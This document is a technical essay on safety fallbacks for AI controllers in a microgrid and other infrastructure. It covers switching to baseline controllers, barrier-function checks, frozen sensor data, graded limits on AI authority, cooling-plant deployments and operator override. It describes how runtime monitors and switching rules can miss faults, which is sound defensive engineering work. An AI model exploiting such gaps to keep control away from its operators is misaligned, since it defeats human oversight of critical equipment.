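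A baseline controller can adjust to changing conditions, so with good data it could run the microgrid indefinitely. Suppose it starts the diesel generator when the battery charge falls below 30% and stops it at 80%. If it receives the same frozen 50% charge reading as the AI, it would also leave the generator off, and the battery would run empty even though the log recorded a prompt, correct handover.

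To reduce the risk of such shared faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The second signal can be crude, such as the voltage of a lithium iron phosphate battery, which becomes informative again below roughly 15% charge. At 15%, the battery can supply 1.2 MW for another 7.5 minutes before it reaches the reserve, and the diesel needs only 30 seconds to start. A baseline controller that also started the diesel on low battery voltage would still work despite the frozen reading, provided the voltage signal did not come through the same gateway.

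Late data can also destabilize a conventional controller. *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid* (2026) simulates a scheme that coordinates several batteries over communication links. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, the voltages oscillated slightly and settled more slowly. With 1,000 milliseconds, they diverged, and the system became stable again only with lower control gains, which make the controller react less strongly to each error. A baseline controller that takes over because messages are late may therefore need lower gains than usual.

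Another solution is to use a baseline controller that does not depend on communication links. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), each solar inverter relies on its own voltage measurement for stability and uses data from elsewhere only to improve performance. Losing the links would make control less efficient but should not make it unstable.

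Disconnecting is safe for equipment the rest of the grid can do without. A large grid can usually lose one solar plant, although in Spain in 2025 many plants disconnected within seconds and drove the voltage higher. In the isolated example microgrid, the battery's inverter holds the frequency, so shutting it down while the diesel is off blacks out every customer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction between vehicles. A car can pull over and stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in circles until a person can intervene.

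### The Simplex design

Simplex is a formal design from the 1990s for handing over to a baseline controller. It combines an AI or other advanced controller that nobody has proved safe, a baseline controller that engineers can prove safe, and a rule that determines which one runs the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for systems built around today's large AI models. Simplex is appealing because engineers can replace or retrain the AI without proving the new version safe.

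Fighter aircraft already use a related system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 and the aircraft went into a dive. Software detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It overrode a person rather than an AI, but like a fallback controller, it had to take control while recovery was still possible.

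Switching to the simpler controller only after a limit is broken is too late. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy every limit now from the smaller set from which a controller can keep satisfying them. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is only in the first set.

The same distinction applies to the example microgrid. Let b be the battery's power, τ the number of seconds until the diesel is ready, and r the rate at which the one-minute cloud cuts solar output, 0.8/60 or about 0.0133 MW per second. The battery power still to spare when the diesel takes over, if the cloud arrives now and someone starts the diesel at once, is

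h = 1.5 − b − rτ

At the start b is 1.2 MW and τ is 30, so h = 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.1 MW. The microgrid is within all its limits, but it will be 0.1 MW short if the cloud comes. No fallback that begins at that point can prevent the shortfall, so the switching rule has to stop the AI from leaving the diesel off in such a state.

Once the baseline controller starts the diesel, τ falls by one each second while the cloud raises b by r, so h stays constant. If the AI leaves the diesel off, τ stays at 30 and h falls by 0.067 MW in each 5-second step. The AI may therefore keep the diesel off only while h is above 0.067 MW, which is when the battery supplies less than about 1.03 MW.

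### Deriving the BC-Simplex switching condition

This calculation is a simple case of a method called BC-Simplex, which Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, worked out for general systems. It begins with a barrier function h(x), where x is the plant's state. The function is negative in every unsafe state, and while the baseline controller is in charge it satisfies

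dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

Here σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. For example, if σ(h) = ah with a > 0, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), so a positive h can shrink but never reaches zero. Any state with a positive h is therefore recoverable, meaning the baseline controller can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on.

The AI's commands come with no such guarantee, so the rule predicts what each one would do. If η is the control period and u the AI's proposed command, a Taylor expansion estimates h at the end of the period:

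ĥ(x, u) = h + h′η + h″η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives come from a model of the plant under command u. Stopping after n terms leaves an error, which is no larger than

λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

The maximum covers every state in the plant's operating range, which has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The bound is valid only if the plant stays in that range for the whole step. To guarantee this, Damare and colleagues calculate the most that each variable could fall or rise in one step and move the limits inwards by those amounts. A plant that begins the step inside this restricted range cannot leave the full range before the next decision.

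The forward switching condition hands control to the baseline controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x is outside the restricted range.

If neither is true, the error bound holds and h will still be positive at the end of the step, so the baseline controller can safely take over then. Repeating this argument at every step proves safety, provided the plant starts in a recoverable state. In the microgrid example, h falls in a straight line, so λ is zero and ĥ is h − 0.067.

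The published proof has a small gap. It treats the value predicted for the end of a step as a lower limit for the whole step, so it could miss a brief dip below zero partway through. Such a dip is unlikely in a step of a few milliseconds, but for an AI that acts every 5 seconds, the rule should use the lowest value predicted during the step.

A reverse switching condition returns control to the AI. It requires

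h(x) ≥ mη|dh/dt|

and a state that would stay within the operating range for m steps. Choosing m greater than 1 prevents rapid switching back and forth. Damare and colleagues regard this condition as a rule of thumb with no effect on safety, since the forward condition applies again afterwards. As written, though, their logic checks only the reverse condition at the moment of return, so the AI's first command skips the forward check. Requiring both conditions would fix this. A smooth return also needs more than a safe value of h, especially for a diesel generator that should not start and stop every few seconds.

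### The 2022 microgrid tests

Damare and colleagues tested BC-Simplex on a real-time simulator. The grid and all the power equipment were simulated, and no operator took part. The AI was a small neural network that controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, and the baseline was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power. The safety limit was within 3% of 0.48 kV.

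| Configuration | Average settling time, AI | Average settling time, baseline | Starting states found that made the AI fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected to the main grid, solar only | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 of 100,000 |
| Isolated, solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 of 100,000 |
| Isolated, solar, diesel and discharging battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 of 100,000 |

The control period was 3.2 milliseconds, the longest the simulator allowed. The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 milliseconds, so each of its commands arrived one period late. The switching rule ran inside the simulator, where it could still check a late command against the current state.

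To test whether the rule switched too early, the team replaced the AI with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs with the microgrid connected to the main grid, the rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, at 0.4921 kV. Without the rule, the voltage passed the 0.4944 kV limit after 130.2 steps. The rule therefore switched only about 9 milliseconds before a violation would have occurred. That is enough time for an inverter, but not for a diesel generator that takes 30 seconds to start, unless the barrier function includes the starting time.

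The failures in the last column came from a deliberate search for states in which the network would output a dangerous command. All 19 led to a violation when the AI ran alone, and none did with BC-Simplex. The readings appear to have matched the microgrid's simulated state, so the runs tested bad commands rather than bad data.

The method also assumed that the battery would not switch between charging and discharging during a run. The example microgrid's battery does both, and its diesel generator starts and stops, so the published proof would need to be extended to cover this microgrid.

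### When the measured state is wrong

The proof does not allow for sensor error. In it, x is the plant's actual state, and λ covers only the terms missing from the Taylor expansion. In the dummy-controller test, the rule switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, only 0.46% below the voltage limit. If the sensor had been reading 0.5% low, the true voltage at that reading would have been 0.4946 kV, already over the limit.

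Both controllers also used the same two components of the current at the inverter as inputs, so a wrong current reading could have caused errors in the AI and then in the baseline controller that replaced it. Damare and colleagues left noise and other uncertainty to future work.

A small, bounded error is easy to allow for. If the example microgrid's battery power reads 0.1 MW low, the rule lets the AI leave the diesel off at a true 1.13 MW, and the one-minute cloud can then leave the microgrid 0.1 MW short. Lowering the limit from 1.03 to 0.93 MW restores the margin. A frozen charge reading is harder to allow for because its error keeps growing, but the energy count described earlier raises an alarm once the reported and calculated charge differ by 3 percentage points. If the count is accurate, a margin of just over 3 points is enough. The data check and the switching rule need to use the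 same 3-point threshold, which is a good reason to design and test them together.

Late detection also weakens the guarantee. In the theory presented in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the fallback's guarantee applies only if every set of actions the monitor approved earlier was safe. If the monitor has approved commands for half an hour based on a false charge reading, the baseline controller may take over in a state it cannot recover from.

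Some systems switch to the simpler controller when the AI is unsure instead of when a limit is near. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes an AI for local grids that hands over to a conventional optimisation program when a measure of its uncertainty passes a threshold. The designers set the threshold from past critical cases so that the fallback would cover a chosen share of them. This should help when conditions are unlike the training data. It would probably not catch a battery charge reading frozen at 50%, because that is one of the most common readings an AI could receive.

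### Black-Box Simplex

For complicated equipment, engineers may be unable to prove any baseline controller safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues removed the need for this proof in Black-Box Simplex by checking command sequences while the system runs. At each step, the AI proposes a command, and the baseline controller builds a sequence that begins with it. A decision module then simulates the sequence. If the sequence would keep the system safe indefinitely, the module stores it and sends the first command. If the sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed.

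A permanently safe sequence keeps the plant within its limits while it runs and for as long as its final command is repeated afterward, under any disturbance the model allows. Black-Box Simplex can therefore end up holding its last command, but only after a check has shown that this is safe. In the example microgrid, no fixed diesel set-point would pass that check, because the battery eventually empties without sun if the set-point is below 2.0 MW and eventually fills with sun if it is 2.0 MW or above. A sequence could pass if its final command told the diesel's governor to follow the load, as long as the fuel lasted.

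Mehmood and colleagues proved that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module accepts only such sequences. They also proved that a good enough AI keeps control throughout, if the baseline controller and decision module never miss a safe plan. Their demonstrations used simulated robots and F-16 aircraft, not power equipment.

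| | BC-Simplex | Black-Box Simplex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline controller | Proved safe in advance | Needs no proof |
| Check at each step | A quick formula | A simulation of the whole plan |
| What takes over | The baseline controller | The last plan that passed |
| What both need | An accurate model and the true state | An accurate model and the true state |

The last row matters most for degraded data. With a frozen charge reading, the decision module would simulate every plan from 50% and could approve one that emptied the battery.

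A system can also have more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a Simplex design for vehicles that has several backup controllers. These can also hand control to one another, and some can recover from states where others cannot. A microgrid might use the baseline controller when the AI crashes and a fixed diesel setting when the charge reading is in doubt.

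### Measurement error and delay in recent work

The clearest recent treatment of measurement error concerns conventional inverters rather than AI. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed a filter that adds a power correction when the local frequency approaches a limit. It uses a barrier function like BC-Simplex's but adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. An ideal version would need data from the whole grid, so each inverter runs an approximation based on its own frequency measurement. Starting from the same state, the approximation can drift from the ideal by at most

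K (εc + ē/γ)

where ε is the filter's response time, ē limits the measurement error, γ describes how quickly disturbances die out, and K and c are constants for the grid and filter. A faster filter shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. No amount of speed makes up for a bad measurement.

In a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese suddenly added 525 MW of load. The filters kept the frequency at every controlled inverter within 0.07 Hz of normal, while the frequency at several inverters fell below that band without them. When the inverters had limited power to spare, the frequency at one fell below the band even with its filter. The simulation included the lag of the frequency-measuring circuits, but the tests did not inject false readings. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese left delays in measurement and in the inverters' power response to future work. *Multi-time-scale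 Control of Power Systems* (2026) adds that calculating how fast the frequency is changing can amplify noise, so engineers have to design the measuring circuit and the filter together.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a general study of barrier functions, shows that a suitably designed controller keeps its full safety guarantee while errors in the estimated state stay small. Beyond a threshold, it guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set of states, some of which are outside the original limits. Designers can raise the threshold to allow for larger errors, but then the controller may react sharply to tiny changes in its readings.

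One way to handle delayed data is to train the AI to tolerate it. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller that damps oscillations between distant generators and is trained to perform well in the worst cases of delay. In simulations of a 68-node grid, it outperformed conventional methods that estimated the delay incorrectly, but it had no separate fallback. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), recommends both giving the AI information about delays and adding a backup controller or safety filter. That seems right, because training cannot help once messages stop altogether.

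*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) came closest to a complete fallback for AI on a large grid. In a 140-node simulation, an AI proposed adjustments to 48 generators every tenth of a second. One check predicted each proposal's effect on line flows, and another predicted the lowest frequency over the next second. If either check failed, the system sent the conventional controller's command instead.

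The checks rejected about 1% of proposals under the conditions used in training. When Shamseldein restored the grid's original inertia (the resistance of its rotating machines to changes in frequency), the checks rejected 99.9%, so the fallback had in effect replaced the AI. Frequency stayed at 60 Hz, but this is weak evidence that the fallback was safe, because the simulation balanced supply and demand at every step whichever controller was active. The AI, both checks and the conventional controller used the same measured state. Shamseldein listed delayed and corrupted measurements as the next things to test.

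### Testing a fallback

A fallback test should run the same fault with and without the fallback, as Damare and colleagues did with their dummy controller, and measure how close the system came to a limit. The table shows such a test for the example microgrid, where the charge reading freezes at 31%, just before the baseline controller would have started the diesel. The fallback here runs the diesel at 1.5 MW whenever the charge reading is in doubt.

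| Measure | How to take it | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection time | From the start of the fault to the alarm | 4.5 minutes with the energy count |
| Switching time | From the alarm until the diesel carries load | Up to 35 seconds, including 30 to start |
| Electrical transient | Largest swings in frequency, voltage and battery power after the switch | Battery goes from supplying 1.2 MW to absorbing 0.3 MW; the bench measures the rest |
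| Safety margin left | True distance to the nearest limit once the diesel carries load | 26 minutes of supply above the reserve |

Testers must calculate the margin from the simulator's true charge, since the displayed charge would still be 31%. Without the fallback, the battery would reach its reserve after 31.5 minutes. Testers should report the smallest margin across all runs as well as the average, and repeat the test with a cloud arriving just before the alarm.

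Testers should freeze the charge reading for the AI alone, then for both the AI and the baseline controller. If the diesel starts only in the first case, the two controllers share a point of failure. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report its output as unknown or degraded when its data fail, instead of passing on a doubtful value. With this interface, the baseline controller can have an explicit rule for an unknown charge, and the test can confirm that the warning reaches it.

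The transient depends partly on how long the baseline controller has been on standby. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to remove a lasting offset. After hours on standby, this total may be large, and the controller's first command can jump suddenly. Restarting the bench before each run would clear the total, so some runs should let the AI operate for several hours before the fault.

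In other runs, testers should crash the AI, delay its commands and falsely trigger the data check. A false alarm uses some fuel when it starts the diesel, but frequent false alarms may tempt operators to disable the fallback. Testers should also stop the baseline controller before the AI fails. In that case, the diesel's own controller has to detect that no valid commands are arriving and start the engine.

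## Reducing the AI's authority in steps

A fallback usually replaces the AI altogether, but designers can instead withdraw part of its authority and leave it the tasks that the remaining data still support. A typical scheme has five steps.

| Step | What the AI may do | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide limits | Send any set-point the equipment can follow | The AI keeps acting |
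| Narrow limits | Send set-points close to the baseline controller's | The AI keeps acting within a smaller range |
| Approval | Prepare commands and wait | The baseline controller runs the plant |
| Advice only | Make recommendations, with no link to the controls | The baseline controller runs the plant |
| Disconnection | Nothing | The baseline controller runs the plant |

At the approval step, the example microgrid's AI would have to slow down, perhaps to one proposed diesel set-point every five minutes.

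*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches similar levels of oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure: full automation for balancing load within milliseconds, supervision for steady operation, and mandatory approval for restoring service. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the AI works. A system may switch between these modes or run several at once. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it experimentally. It also points to a difficulty with the ladder, because stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis. If bad data trigger the approval step, the operator has a new stream of decisions to make on top of the alarms. Narrowing the AI's limits adds no such work, so it is probably the better first response to a sudden fault.

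### Narrower limits on the example microgrid

For this example, the baseline controller simply runs the diesel generator at 1.6 MW. The AI may choose any set-point within Δ of that figure, up to the generator's 2.5 MW rating. The charge reading has frozen at 50% while the true charge is 20%, so the AI runs the diesel as low as it may. The battery then supplies

2.0 − 0.8 − (1.6 − Δ) = Δ − 0.4 MW

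and has 0.3 MWh left above its reserve.

| Limit Δ | Lowest diesel output | Battery with full sun | Time until the reserve | Battery if solar output drops to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 MW | Off | Supplies 1.2 MW | 15 minutes | Would have to supply 2.0 MW, 0.5 MW too much |
| 0.8 MW | 0.8 MW | Supplies 0.4 MW | 45 minutes | Supplies 1.2 MW |
| 0 | 1.6 MW | Charges at 0.4 MW | Not reached | Supplies 0.4 MW |

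Without sun, the battery has to supply Δ + 0.4 MW, so any limit on Δ up to 1.1 MW keeps it within its 1.5 MW rating. Besides giving half an hour, a limit of 0.8 MW therefore protects against a cloud, but only once the diesel is running.

The AI still won't detect when the 45 minutes run out, so the 0.8 MW limit needs a deadline. For example, the limit could drop to zero if nobody has restored a trustworthy charge reading after 20 minutes. The battery would have used 0.13 MWh by then, leaving 0.17 MWh above the reserve. After dark, the battery would still supply 0.4 MW even with a limit of zero, so this simple baseline would need an operator or a better rule.

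The method also depends on the baseline being right. If the same frozen reading led the baseline controller to keep the diesel off, the permitted range would centre on zero. Narrowing it would then force the AI to leave the diesel off, even if the AI had other evidence that the battery was low. Testers should narrow the limits at least once while the baseline also has bad data.

### What sets the step

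Data quality, the model's confidence and grid conditions can each set the highest step of authority the AI is allowed. For data quality, the microgrid could compare the reported charge with the charge calculated from the energy count described earlier, and narrow the AI's limits when the two differ by 3 percentage points.

Low model confidence can trigger a warning before it triggers a reduction in the AI's authority. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes a design by Marot and colleagues in which the AI alerts grid operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. The framework also includes choosing the mode of interaction among the system's eight core functions.

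Grid conditions can lower the limits before anything goes wrong. National Grid's *NGED Active Network Management Guidance* (2023) describes a British scheme that limits generators on local networks. In its example, three parallel circuits can each carry 12 MVA (megavolt-amperes, a measure of total loading). The scheme holds each to 8 MVA, so that if one fails, the other two carry 12 MVA each. It can then lower the limit to 6 MVA each, which cuts the total that generators may send from 24 to 12 MVA, so that the last circuit could carry all of it if a second circuit failed.

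The system should apply the lowest of the three maximum steps set by data quality, model confidence and grid conditions, because an average can hide a low one. Suppose the steps run from 0 for disconnection to 4 for acting within wide limits. A frozen charge reading might set the data quality maximum at 1, while model confidence and grid conditions both allow 4. The average is 3, which would leave the AI acting within narrow limits, but the minimum is 1, which would allow it only to give advice.

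### Testing the steps

Worse data should never increase the AI's authority. To check this, testers can play a recording through the software that sets the step, add one fault to the recording, and play it again. The second run should never allow the AI more authority than the first did at the same point in the recording. A live comparison is harder to interpret, because reducing authority starts the diesel, which charges the battery and may later justify a higher step.

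Software can fail this test if it takes the minimum of whatever scores are available. A suspect meter's low score limits the AI's authority until the meter's link fails completely. The score then drops out of the calculation, and authority rises. Software that measures data quality by noise has a similar flaw. It rates a solar reading as poor while the reading wanders between 0.6 and 0.8 MW, but as perfect once it freezes at 0.7 MW.

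The AI's authority should also not switch rapidly between steps. If the two charge figures differ by 2.9 points, then 3.1, then 2.9 again, the AI could keep starting and stopping the diesel. One remedy is to narrow the limits immediately at 3 points but widen them only after the difference has stayed below 1 point for 15 minutes. Testers can hold the difference near 3 points for an hour, with some noise, and count step changes and diesel starts. The 15-minute rule allows at most four increases in authority an hour.

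Every device and display must be on the same step. The worst mismatch would be a screen that shows "advice only" while the diesel controller still accepts the AI's commands, so the controller should enforce the limit itself and report it to the AI and the screen. Testers should change the step while the link to one device is down, then compare the logs. This test does not cover whether the operator notices the change on the screen.

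Confirmation signals help if their meaning is precise. Electricity North West's *Flexible Demand and Generation Connection* (2026), a specification from another British network company, requires a generator's controller to acknowledge a controlled shutdown and then confirm when it is complete. The controller may send this confirmation only for a shutdown it was instructed to make, not when the generator stops for maintenance or because its own protection has acted. Otherwise, control room staff could mistake a generator that might restart at any moment for one that is locked out.

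### Data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known case of an AI being given more authority. In 2016 the company's AI recommended settings and operators carried them out. The operators found this too much effort and asked for the same energy savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly under the operators' supervision.

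Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those in which it had low confidence. It checked the best remaining action against the operators' safety limits, and the local control system checked the action again after receiving it. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then took over. Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it. Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao gave no results from tests with bad data.

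The savings figures also need some caution. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted a 40% figure from 2016 for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from such systems are not always directly comparable.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) described a related system in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They ran it on real cooling plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and broke comfort and equipment limits about as often as the conventional controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning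 For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

The AI's range of action shrank as its uncertainty grew. Ten neural networks predicted the result of each possible action, and the AI kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks, u is the limit and α was set to 1. With a limit of 45°F for the chilled water and a prediction of 44°F, a spread of 0.5°F would pass and a spread of 1.5°F would not. Sometimes conflicting limits eliminated every action. The AI then handed control back to the conventional controller, so limits that became too tight had the same effect as a switch.

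Luo and colleagues also withheld some decisions from the AI. Chillers could start or stop at most once every two hours, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Fixed rules therefore determined how many chillers ran, and the AI adjusted the other settings.

Apart from this, the AI's authority was either on or off. An operator had to turn it on, and only a person could turn it back on after a shutoff. It turned off automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or produced no action, and either company could turn it off by hand.

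The plants' data had many faults, including missing, stuck and jumping readings. Automatic checks caught many of these, but the team noticed others only by watching the AI closely or after it had lost control. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main water sensor. The AI learned to ask that chiller for 47°F water, which gave the permitted 45°F at the main sensor. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same command would have made the water 2°F too warm until the AI adapted. A limit on how far the AI could move from the conventional set-point would have capped that error.

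To make the energy comparison fair, Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours of data after each handover. A safety test would need those hours most, because they contain any disturbance the handover caused.

Later deployments have mostly kept the AI's task small. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021, in which an AI directly set the airflow at one group of data centres. Fan energy fell by 20% on average, temperatures stayed within their limits, and Meta was extending the method to other sites. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, says Equinix also makes small airflow changes within fixed safety limits.

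Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, added a form of approval that does not require a person to check every command. Their system tests a control policy on a digital twin, and experts verify the policy before use. In case studies of a real cooling system, their system saved up to 4.09% compared with conventional control. They also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Even a good policy may need its authority reduced later, because *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that learned cooling controls have performed worse in the field when conditions changed.

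Cooling control leaves more time to correct errors than power control does. The controllers at Google and in Luo and colleagues' trials acted every five minutes, whereas a cloud can push the example microgrid's battery to its limit within half a minute. These deployments support starting with narrow limits but provide little evidence about how quickly a power system must reduce the AI's authority.

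### Weighting the operator's assessment

Authority can also depend on how much the system trusts the operator. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, studied an inverter that loses part of its capacity. The operator estimates the fraction that remains, and an adaptive controller (one that adjusts its own settings as it runs) uses the estimate to regulate voltage. For a single inverter, the controller's working figure is

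c = ηcₒ + (1 − η)

where cₒ is the operator's estimate and η is a confidence factor between 0 and 1. The factor rises with the operator's experience and with good results from earlier assessments.

The 1 in the second term stands for a healthy inverter, so low confidence moves the estimate towards full capacity. If half the capacity is gone and the operator correctly reports 0.5, the controller uses 0.5 when η is 1. When η is 0.2, it uses 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9, almost twice the capacity that exists. This protects against an operator who reports nonexistent damage, but it breaks the rule that worse information should never increase authority. A safer formula would replace the 1 with a cautious estimate. η also reflects the operator's record rather than today's data, so an experienced operator looking at a frozen screen would still score highly.

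The operator also sets a caution parameter, μ (unrelated to the average prediction above). When the controller asks for an output v above a soft limit L, the inverter receives

u = (v + μL) / (1 + μ)

The simulation used a soft limit of about 0.6 and a physical limit of 0.7, as fractions of a reference rating. For a request of 0.9, a μ of 1.2 gives 0.74, which is more than the inverter can deliver, while a μ of 10 gives 0.63. The operator can therefore reduce the controller's authority smoothly, but must choose a large enough μ.

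Dehghani and colleagues simulated one inverter connected to a grid. The inverter lost 50% of its capacity at 100 seconds and a further 25% at 150 seconds, and the load increased at 200 seconds. The simulated operator set μ to 1.2 after the first loss and 10 after the second. Voltage stayed within its permitted range throughout. With a conventional fault-tolerant controller, which switches between prepared settings, voltage fell below 90% of nominal after the load increased.

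No real operator took part, and the researchers chose the operator's responses in advance. They never varied η, so the results don't show whether weighting the operator's assessment helps. A useful follow-up would run real operators through the same events, give some operators wrong readings, and compare several values of η.

### Output limits when communications fail

British and Australian network companies already use schemes without AI that reduce the authority of remote equipment when communications fail. In National Grid's scheme, a central computer calculates how much each generator may export, and a panel at the site checks that the generator complies.

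| Stage | What triggers it | What the site does | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Normal operation | Keeps within the limit it receives, normally adjusting within 30 seconds | Continues |
| 1 | A slow response, lost communications or an order | Goes to a preset output, 0 MW by default | Automatically, when the trigger clears |
| 2 | Failure to obey stage 1, or an order | Opens its circuit breaker | By hand, from the control centre or on site |

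After a communications failure, the panel waits for a period chosen for that site before applying stage 1. National Grid warns that wrong settings can cause "hunting", in which a site that responds too slowly drops to zero, returns to stage 0 and repeats the cycle. To keep noise from triggering a reduction, the panel also ignores deviations smaller than a set amount, between 100 and 1,000 kW.

Before a site connects, engineers trigger stages 1 and 2 locally and from the control centre. They check that the site confirms each signal, reduces its output in time and recovers after a reset. The guidance does not list cutting the communication link among these tests, although a real cut would also test the delay and the detection of the lost link.

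Two neighbouring companies can require different responses to the same fault. Both send limits as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current near zero indicates a broken circuit. National Grid then expects the site to go to 0 MW, while Electricity North West tells it to hold its last set-point and telephone the control centre. A 4 milliamp signal also permits full export on National Grid's export channel but means zero export on Electricity North West's. A controller configured for the wrong company could therefore export at full power when ordered to stop. National Grid's tests include sending several set-points to catch such errors.

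A fault further upstream is harder for the site to detect. If Electricity North West's control centre loses contact with its own terminal at the site, the generator still receives a valid current signal, but the limit it carries is out of date. The terminal must therefore act on its own, for example by setting the limit to zero or opening the circuit breaker.

South Australia uses similar limits for household solar panels. In 2019 the network company SA Power Networks and Tesla tested export limits that varied by time and place. AGL's *No junk mail please* (2022) reports that the trial demonstrated a safe, well-defined response to lost communications. A larger field trial ran from September 2021 to June 2023, according to SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024). Customers can now choose between a fixed limit of up to 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible one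 that the company updates over the internet, as SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* explains.

If a flexible system loses its connection and nobody restores it within a "reasonable timeframe", its export limit drops to 1.5 kW, according to the South Australian Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023). New systems also start at 1.5 kW or less and stay there until they pass a test, so the installer can check the fail-safe limit before the system gets a higher one.

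Restricting exports is safe for an overloaded local network, but it can cause trouble elsewhere if many sites do it at once. If 100,000 homes were each exporting 5 kW and a shared internet failure cut them all to 1.5 kW, the wider grid would lose 350 MW. Giving homes different delays would spread out the loss.

### Steps or a single switch

A gradual reduction lessens the impact of false alarms. Narrowing the microgrid's limit to 0.8 MW can halve the diesel output that a false alarm requires, compared with handing over to the baseline. Designers can therefore use more sensitive checks. For example, when the battery is supplying 1.2 MW, an energy count with a tolerance of 3 percentage points detects the frozen charge reading more than 10 minutes sooner than one with a tolerance of 10. Smaller changes should also disturb the equipment less.

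A single on/off switch for the AI's control is much easier to test than five steps of authority. Five steps allow 20 changes from one step to another, while a switch allows two. Testing each change with ten kinds of data fault therefore takes 200 trials for the five steps and 20 for the switch. If the AI, the diesel controller and the screen each keep their own record of the current step, there are 125 possible combinations, and the three devices disagree in 120 of them. With a switch, there are eight combinations, and the devices disagree in six. Operators also have less to remember when the AI is either in control or not.

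For the example microgrid, the switch is probably better than reducing authority in steps. The 0.8 MW step avoids at most 0.27 MWh of diesel generation during its 20-minute deadline, and the battery has to recharge later anyway. With one alarm a month, that comes to about 3 MWh a year. Ten alarms a day would bring the figure to nearly 1,000 MWh, but repairing a check that raises so many alarms would matter more than adding steps.

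Intermediate steps make more sense where a complete handover would be disruptive, as when one AI adjusts dozens of generators. They also suit slower decisions, which leave time for approval. Most other systems can sensibly start with Luo and colleagues' arrangement, which has fixed limits, a switch that turns the AI off automatically, and a requirement that a person turn it back on. Engineers can add a step later if they find in the logs that the switch often acts on minor faults.

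## Operator override

A switch that turns the AI off automatically works only for faults that its designers anticipated. For any other fault, an operator has to notice the problem and take over. In the example microgrid, only blocking the AI's commands can be the worst way to take over, although it sounds the most cautious. If the diesel generator is off when the operator blocks the AI, it stays off while the battery runs down. The override button should therefore be labeled with its result, such as "run diesel at 1.5 MW and lock out the AI".

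### From the operator's desk to the diesel

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login | The control system checks who the operator is and whether that person may control the diesel | The session has expired |
| Priority | The diesel controller ranks the operator's command above the AI's | The controller obeys whichever command arrived last |
| Cancellation | The controller discards AI commands already on their way | A delayed "stop" arrives after the operator's "start" |
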